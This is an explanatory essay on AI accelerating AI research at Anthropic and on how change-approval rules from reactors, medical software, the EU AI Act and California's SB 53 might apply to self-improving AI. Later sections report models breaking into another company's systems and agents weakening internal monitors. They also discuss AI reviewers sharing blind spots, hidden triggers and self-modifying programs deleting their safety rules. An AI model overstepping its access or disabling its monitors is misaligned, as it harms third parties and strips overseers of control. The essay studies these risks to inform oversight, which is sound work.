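The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company built the index:

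1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into 378 narrow categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

Claude was therefore rating its own share of the work. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of employees, and Globaia reports that they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. Even people who do the work evidently find it hard to distinguish "collaborates" from "leads". This ambiguity could make the 26% too high or too low, but it probably can't explain a rise from 1% in five months.

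*Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month. People still supervise the agents, but software selects almost everything they review. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second monitor reads the agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer.

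### Why lines of code overstate the gain

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. The resulting figure is probably too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include some that ordinary programs generated.

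Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated Claude's share of code at 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. In October, Infobae reported that, according to a securities filing by the company, Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September. If the filing counted contributions differently, that may explain some of the increase since May.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Infobae, the filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. Neither figure shows how much more productive engineers became. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. If Claude uses 400 lines where an engineer would have used 200, measured output doubles with no added benefit.

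Making code easier to produce also makes less valuable work worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labor exaggerates their value to the company.

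The third reason is that coding is only part of the job. Suppose that research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. A common economic formula for this is:

output = √(code × everything else)

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard models of this kind, and all of them implied a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. He had to assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line written before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If half the code written in 2026 is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and the gain in the example falls to twofold.

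Surveys avoid this problem but have others. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought the question through and other developers have overestimated their gains from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking, which it considers very unlikely.

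METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR said the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

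Faster coding also moves the delay to other parts of the process. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they go in. It estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But the reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a somewhat similar problem, because most of its members also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

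### Eleven weeks inside the company

In August 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff in to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

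METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Before October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. As Bot Mutiny and Globaia report them, METR's estimates of the speedup are:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
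| The same data, analyzed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025 and spent part of the next year catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models to these tests, which would have inflated their scores and made later progress look slower than it was. METR's overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how far the findings extend to messier work.

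Outsiders would have had trouble detecting this speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. Models working alone still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

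Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and speeding up competitors would be unlikely to make oversight easier. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

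Globaia also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusions. Anthropic says that 6% of its research computing went to safety during one week in July. This is probably an underestimate, because the company counted work that served both purposes as capabilities work.

The government monitors inside Lehman Brothers had power over the bank but often failed to ask questions or act on what they learned. METR asked good questions and was given much better data than any previous outsider, but it could not make Anthropic do anything. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but they would presumably still depend on the company's permission. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena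 Anthropic instead, which would at least require the company to answer.

Even the full evidence might not show whether the process is recursive in the sense that matters most. Scores that rise twice as fast could reflect one large gain that doesn't repeat, or a loop in which *k*, the further improvement that each improvement brings, is above 1. Globaia cites three writers at the publication Scheme who argue that METR's data fit both equally well. If the pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate, but a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts four or five years' worth if the pace feeds on itself. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project.

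### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that it wrote for itself about managing the risks of more capable models. It can amend these rules, as a company can amend its bylaws, and the current version took effect in July 2026. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

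- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic has moved closer to saying publicly that it has met the threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it acknowledged a large speedup from AI but did not think the pace of its research had doubled. It had become less confident about this, partly because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests, as Benzinga (2026) reported. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its early November filing for a public sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

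The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two."

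METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold."

Ajeya Cotra goes further and concludes from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She also argues that a doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because it requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done.

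1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year each contributes one unit of progress, for a total of two. Doubling the total to four, with compute still contributing one, requires algorithms to contribute three. Depending on how much each normally contributes and how much of the speedup is due to AI, Cotra puts the increase at two to three times.
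2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is √(labor × compute). With compute unchanged, doubling the rate requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

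Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which she finds encouraging for this estimate. This support is weak because informal reports are open to the same doubts as the March survey. The second step also assumes that extra labor can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, and research on this has so far been inconclusive.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. The policy refers to *overall* capabilities, while METR's twofold estimate covers well-specified tasks. The AI Futures Project calculates that if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That falls short if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but as Cotra describes the condition, the acceleration only has to be plausibly attributable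 to AI. She is probably right that METR's central estimate meets this condition. The 1.4 figure is the best reason for doubt, and Anthropic can hardly rule out either answer with the evidence it has made public.

### What the "self" is

The process covered by Anthropic's figures might be a model improving itself or a company reorganizing itself. Mythos Preview doesn't become a better model by helping to train the next one, so if anything is improving itself, it is either the series of Claude models or Anthropic as a whole.

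In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) disputes that self-improvement involves a "self" in any useful sense. Companies train models on problems whose answers a program can check, he argues, and METR's benchmarks contain the same kind of problems, so better scores on them don't show that a model can direct its own development. In his view, an improvement loop works only if an automatic signal, such as a test result, can stand in for human judgment. The loop then improves a particular automated step, and someone still has to choose the signal and change it when it stops being useful.

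He also doubts that models can keep improving on their own output, because thousands of agents with the same training tend toward the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. As evidence he cites a study in which models worked on research questions from papers submitted to a major AI conference but not yet published, and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. The models could build the software for an experiment, but they did not respond well to feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed.

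This is a good argument against a sealed system that improves forever without people. It is weaker against what Anthropic describes, because the company's researchers still choose questions and notice dead ends. Favaro and Clark argue that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. If they are right, progress could accelerate a great deal even if Claude never developed good research judgment, because each researcher would direct much more work.

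On one reading, Anthropic is a company reorganizing its research around a new tool. It still has managers who can cancel a project, a board that can replace the managers, and courts and regulators above the board. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it will have to report changes to its bylaws or board on Form 8-K, but no such rule requires it to report that Claude's share of its research has risen from 1% to 26%. Investors learned of the approaching threshold from the share filing, though, which suggests that securities law can sometimes apply to this kind of change.

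On the other reading, those people keep their positions, but Claude increasingly makes the choices that shape the next model. It writes much of the training code and training data, proposes experiments, and reviews the work of other copies of Claude. A researcher who approves a finished result sees only the options Claude pursued. The training data matter especially because even careful checking may miss a problem in them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

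Company directors delegate in this way too when they approve plans that managers wrote, often knowing little about the alternatives. A chief executive can also groom a successor, but doesn't create that person's character and interests, whereas the data and scoring rules used in training help determine what the next Claude will tend to do. For now the first reading describes Anthropic better, because people still set the goals, allocate the computing power and decide what to release. It will become less accurate if they approve Claude's proposals mainly because they can't evaluate them, even if nobody's formal powers change.

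In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern has a supervisor who assigns the work and can stop it, and OpenAI used that power in 2026. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in early September that it had paused some of its training after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

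## Rules for approving changes to devices, reactors and AI systems

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training. Operators of American nuclear plants and companies that sell medical software have less freedom. A regulator approves the original design, and the company has to get approval again before it makes certain changes. The regulator could not keep up if it had to review every replaced bolt, but without any further review, the plant or device might soon be quite different from the one it approved.

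### Reactors: small departures from a known design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor on the basis of a safety analysis report. This describes the plant, its procedures, the accidents that could happen and the calculations of what they would do. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 then lets the operator change the plant or its procedures without asking, as long as the license's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a license amendment first if the change would:

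- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered by the report, or in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
- make a new type of accident possible, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
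- depart from the method of evaluation used in the report.

NEI (2000), a draft guide by the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sets numerical limits on what counts as "minimal". If an operator calculates the frequency of an accident, an increase is minimal if it is no more than 10% or leaves the frequency below one in a million. The NRC endorsed the final guide that November in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

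For the consequences of an accident, the guide compares the increase in the radiation dose with the margin that remains:

allowed increase = 10% × (legal limit − current dose)

The new dose must also stay within a lower guideline for that type of accident. Suppose an accident while moving fuel would give a person at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem. The legal limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem. The operator may add up to 25 rem, so it can make a change that raises the dose to 70 rem without the NRC's approval. At another plant, the same accident would give a dose of 25 rem, and the allowed increase is 27.5 rem. A change that raised the dose there to 65 rem would need approval, even though the dose would be lower than at the first plant. Whether a change needs approval depends mainly on how far it moves the plant from its current analysis, and only partly on how dangerous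 the plant ends up.

Changes to an operator's staffing can fall under the rule too. In one of NEI's examples, a plant wants to replace 8-hour shifts with 12-hour shifts, which means workers would make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety report assumes that a broken pipe could go unnoticed for four hours, so the new schedule needs a full written evaluation even though the pipe itself is unchanged.

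Operators must evaluate interdependent changes together, which makes it harder to split a large change into pieces that look harmless. But they evaluate unrelated changes separately, and each approved or permitted change becomes part of the baseline for the next. Eight successive 10% increases would more than double an accident's frequency (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The guide limits this accumulation by requiring approval when an accident moves into a more frequent category, such as from once in a plant's lifetime to once a year. Hungary's constitutional judges had no such limit when they reviewed changes one at a time.

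The NRC sees very few of these changes in advance. Its staff estimated in 2015 that operators screened about 475 changes per reactor each year and fully evaluated about five of them, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016). The eight criteria led operators to request an amendment only about once per site every ten years.

Operators keep a written evaluation of each change that requires one and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. But the audit reported that headquarters staff would stop reviewing these summaries in October 2016, and managers said inspections of a sample would be enough. Some inspectors found even the guide's definition of "more than minimal" unclear. One inspector with over ten years' experience had consulted the original rulemaking documents to work out what it meant.

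### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison used this rule to install new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 without asking the NRC to approve the design. One of them leaked on January 31, 2012. The estimated dose to the public was tiny, but the company found serious wear in more than 100 tubes. In June 2013 it announced that both reactors would close permanently.

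NRC officials and the agency's inspector general disagreed about how far the 50.59 rule was to blame for the tube wear at San Onofre. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) traced the wear to a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than expected, and called the problems with the use of 50.59 "tangential to the technical cause." The inspector general found that the NRC missed a chance to notice the design changes during a 2009 inspection, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that the company should have requested a license amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

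Both accounts can be right. The rule did not cause the design error, but a request for an amendment would have sent the design to engineers who had not worked on it. An operator that evaluates a change using the designer's mistaken calculations is unlikely to find the mistake.

The inspector general also found that the plant's safety report left out many changes made to the old steam generators over 25 years. The NRC had documented reviews of only two of the six updates made to the report in a decade. A rule that compares each change with a written baseline works badly if the baseline is out of date.

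The NRC proposed in July 2026 to loosen 50.59. Operators could use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal, and they could change some methods of evaluation without approval, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). To change those methods without approval, they would need an NRC-approved program for checking their models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC would then review the program instead of each model.

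This would let operators change parts of the test that their own changes have to pass. It may be reasonable, because the current rule can require an amendment just for using a better calculation. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that a different rule, finalized in October, was the first major reactor rule completed under the same executive order.

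### Medical software: approval in advance

Nuclear operators can make changes that nobody foresaw, provided that the changes are small. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, lets makers of AI software make larger changes if they have described them in advance. They do this in a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain:

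1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their likely effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application for each.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could include retraining the model every year on scans from newer machines. The company would test each version on 2,000 scans not used in training, and release it only if it caught at least 95% of the bleeds without raising more false alarms. It could then sell the fifth version under the first version's approval. It couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumors, because that would be a new medical use.

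*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, suggests that these plans may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as updates that people make, so in principle it leaves room for continual learning. But the FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. A device could keep learning from new scans if each version had to pass the planned test before doctors used it, but a plan would not cover a device that learned from whatever it came across in a hospital and immediately used what it had learned.

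The FDA's approach works without anyone having to explain the model's weights because the task is narrow and has right answers that doctors can check, such as whether a patient has a bleed.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. Its strictest product rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, usually the system's developer, must assess whether the system complies before selling it and again after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

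Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. If another company makes a substantial modification, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

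Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under these rules, somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses enough computing power. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider only if it uses more than 10²⁵. The Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would fall below it.

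This test applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further development by the original provider after the large first training run belongs to the same model's life cycle. Anthropic could therefore retrain a released Claude many times without it counting as a new model, but its duties for that model would continue.

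The computing power used to make a change is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the change affects behavior. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on a coding benchmark just by editing its scaffold. Goel and colleagues gave models hidden triggers with small weight changes. Both kinds of change would take far less than one-third of the computing power used in the original training.

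Recital 110, part of the introductory text that explains the Act's purpose, lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. But the computing-power test would not show whether people or an earlier model had designed a new model.

### What California requires of frontier developers

The nuclear rule and the FDA's plans are both exceptions to a duty to get approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but does not require them to get approval for changes.

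The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and other major modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in stages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework that covers the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

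Stanford Law School argues that experiments in recursive self-improvement count as internal use, even before the public has access to the resulting model. This matters because most of Claude's work on its successors takes place inside Anthropic. But because a summary of catastrophic risk isn't a record of changes, the state could receive an accurate assessment that the risk was low without learning how much of the company's research Claude now led.

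Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
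- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, an incident might not count if an agent broke out of a test and hacked into another company but hurt nobody and did not deceive its developer. A self-modification that made a system much more capable would not count either, unless it led to one of the four defined incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

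SB 53 doesn't mention recursive self-improvement by name but covers it mainly through the broader idea of internal use. New York's RAISE Act is very similar.

### Private auditors or immediate limits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, thinks legislators should not go much further yet. In FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he predicted that AI agents would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

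In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball argues against setting standards immediately. He accepts that governments have mostly relied on faith in the laboratories and have required no tests of AI systems engineered by other AI systems. But he doubts that officials could write good standards now, and thinks bad ones would probably make safety practices worse. More capable AI will also change which safeguards are possible and which are desirable, so rules written today could soon be out of date.

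He is more worried that nobody checks whether laboratories follow their own safety plans. He compares this to a law that made Walmart publish its accounts but didn't provide for auditors. Within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it said had helped in its own development, a campaign group accused the company of breaking SB 53. There was no trusted body to settle what OpenAI's policy required, so people argued about it online.

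Ball proposes private organizations, overseen by federal agencies, that would verify the laboratories' claims and report both publicly and to the government. Congress could set up this system, or insurers could do so by refusing to cover laboratories that hadn't passed verification. He estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. He also warns that verifiers could become too friendly with the industry, lobby against new competitors or let their checks become a formality. Ball discloses that he advises an organization that works on AI verification and holds a small stake in an AI insurance startup.

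Lehman Brothers' audited accounts still misled investors, which is a good reason to take Ball's warnings seriously. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to the kind of verification Ball wants, except that Anthropic had the right to redact it. A verifier would need a right to information that the laboratory could not withdraw.

Ball's doubts about standards apply best to detailed technical ones. The nuclear rule demands less. It requires a written baseline, written reasons for each significant change, and approval before the operator changes certain methods of evaluation, but it doesn't tell the operator how to design a pump. Officials could probably write such a rule for AI without knowing what the best safeguards will be in 2028. They would still need people able to enforce it, and the NRC had trouble training its own inspectors in a rule that was decades old.

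The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, wants governments to act at once. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to a joint statement by heads of state, its policy director, Brakel (2026), called on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had made the same demand two weeks earlier. Brakel also wants binding independent oversight, no special protection from lawsuits for AI companies, and investment in ways to verify what computer chips are doing, so that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a future agreement.

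The demand is easier to understand after OpenAI lost control of its agents that summer than it would have been in February, when Ball was writing. A temporary limit would also allow time to write better rules. But Brakel's statement doesn't define what companies would have to limit. If the limit covered only systems that revise their own learning procedure, as in Pu and colleagues' definition, Anthropic could probably continue most of its work. If it covered any use of AI to develop the next model, companies would have to stop using tools that now write most of their code.

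The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is trying to settle, with developers and government bodies, which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. It reports that there is still no consensus.

### Where the existing schemes fit

Rules for approving changes generally assume that an overseer has a baseline design, that someone can foresee the range of possible changes or accidents, and that an identifiable company is responsible. How well these assumptions hold depends on whether an AI system modifies its scaffold, modifies its weights or builds a successor.

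Scaffolds fit these approval rules best, because an engineer can compare each edit with the approved version. A developer could also write a plan like those for medical software, under which the agent may edit its instructions and tools but not its permissions or tests, and each edit must pass fixed tests before it takes effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked somewhat like this, but its designers did not know in advance what the edits would be, and the FDA would consider permission for "any edit that works" much too vague.

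The nuclear rule allows unforeseen changes, but only because the safety report lists the accidents that reviewers must check them against. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that can send e-mail, browse the web and write programs, so an engineer reviewing an edit to such an agent could hardly tell whether it made a new type of accident possible.

At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a single agent would make about 2,000 edits a year, a little over four times the number of changes that a reactor's staff screen. The speed of one agent would be a smaller problem than having thousands of agents that each edited themselves differently.

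When a company runs an agent on its own computers, it is usually clear who is responsible for the scaffold. This was much less clear for MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent whose operator was anonymous.

An AI model's weights provide an exact baseline for comparing changes, but they come with nothing like a reactor's safety analysis, so approval has to rest on tests. The FDA can rely on tests for software designed to detect bleeding in the brain, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test, and testers could easily miss a hidden trigger that changes its behavior.

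If a model learns continually, automatic tests could check each new version before it replaces the approved one. This would work only if the model could not alter the tests or learn to pass them without behaving well elsewhere.

A company is usually clearly responsible for a successor model, but the range of changes is the hardest to foresee. Developers train a new model partly to get abilities the old one lacked, and they can't list all of these beforehand. It therefore makes sense to treat a successor as a new design and assess it afresh, much as the EU treats a model from a new large training run.

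A fresh assessment is less independent if the earlier model helped to write the tests. The nuclear rule partly addresses this by requiring approval when an operator departs from the report's method of evaluation. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it needs no approval. Anthropic could therefore amend its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" and tell the public up to a month later.

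## When self-improvement passes beyond oversight: the proposed criteria

Anthropic's threshold measures how fast AI research is going, which says little about whether anyone can still control it. Writers on self-improvement have suggested, more or less explicitly, four other signs that a system has passed beyond oversight:

- it changes faster than people can review the changes;
- it can alter its overseer;
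- it, or its owner, supplies everything the overseer knows;
- the overseer can read its changes but cannot judge them.

Firms and states show some of these signs too, but courts and voters still sometimes bring them under control. A useful criterion therefore has to identify something that ordinary institutions cannot cope with.

### Rate

Suppose AI agents make 100 changes a day to their own software, and a company's engineers can review 40. The backlog grows by 60 changes a day and reaches 1,800 after 30 days. If the engineers review the changes in order, they will reach the last of day 30's changes on day 75.

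How much the backlog matters depends on whether a change takes effect before its review. If every change has to wait, oversight still works, but the backlog slows the agents down and the company gives up more than half of its possible improvements. The company will be tempted to stop waiting if its competitors don't wait. If changes take effect immediately, the agents will have built 45 days of further work on a bad change by the time an engineer sees it.

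Companies can try to catch more harmful changes with the same 40 reviews. Suppose that 5 of each day's 100 changes are harmful and that an engineer who reads a harmful change always recognizes it.

If the engineers sample 40 changes at random, they find two of the five on average. They miss all five only about 7% of the time, so they would soon learn that something was wrong. But a 60% chance of missing any given one is far too high if a single change could do great damage.

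*Ranking by risk.* A good ranking might put four of the five harmful changes among the 40 the engineers read. Reactor operators do this, fully evaluating only about one change in a hundred. Ranking fails when a harmful change looks routine, as a one-line instruction to skip a security check might. If all five look routine, the engineers find none and would have done better choosing at random.

A second AI model can review all 100 changes. Suppose it catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The engineers then have 13 or 14 flagged changes to read, and can use their remaining reviews to check a random sample of the others.

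This works much less well if the reviewer shares the author's faults. A model that checks its own work has already fixed the mistakes it can see, so most of the remaining ones are mistakes it can't see, and a reviewer with similar training will probably miss them too. If three of the five harmful changes are of this kind, and the reviewer catches 10% of these and 80% of the other two, it finds 1.9 on average, slightly fewer than random sampling does. Adding random checks raises the total to 2.9.

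| How the engineers use 40 reviews | Harmful changes found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.0 |
| Riskiest 40, with a good ranking | 4.0 |
| Riskiest 40, when harmful changes look routine | 0 |
| AI reviewer with unrelated faults, plus random checks | 4.3 |
| AI reviewer with the author's faults, plus random checks | 2.9 |

The real rates are unknown, but there is some evidence that automatic reviewers are too generous. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents carried out research and wrote it up. Automatic reviewers who saw only the papers rated the best agent's work about as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. Reviewers who also examined the underlying code and data, and people who checked the reviews, found these ratings too favorable.

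The same survey reports a more hopeful case, in which an AI system ran the later stages of another model's training for several weeks without human help. Partway through, it found that new versions were setting records on its own test without improving on an outside one, and it began to treat high scores on its own test as suspicious. But it could discover the problem only because it had a score it had not produced itself.

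A high rate of change therefore seriously strains oversight, but it does not by itself put self-improvement beyond oversight as long as somebody can delay the changes.

### Write access

Nobody can delay a system's changes to itself if the system can disable whatever is delaying them. Hungary's parliament similarly weakened the country's constitutional court. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to weaken its internal monitors.

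*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues mathematically that no safety rule is secure inside a program that can rewrite itself. It starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that below a certain level of complexity a machine could build only simpler machines, while above it each generation could be more complex than the last. The paper proposes a similar "introspection threshold" for self-improvement. To cross it, a program needs a complete description of itself and the ability to simulate its own behavior.

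Let *f* be a simulation that runs for a limited number of steps, *V* the evaluator that judges the result, and *M* the procedure that modifies the code. One round turns the program *e* into a new program *e′*:

e′ = M(V(f(e)))

*M* and *V* are part of *e*, so a later version can contain different ones. The paper's main theorem is that a program of this kind can turn into any other program in a finite number of rounds. For any safety rule in the code, some series of rounds would therefore delete the rule or the evaluator that enforces it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule is guaranteed to survive only if it is enforced from outside by something the program cannot alter, such as hardware, a separate program or an institution.

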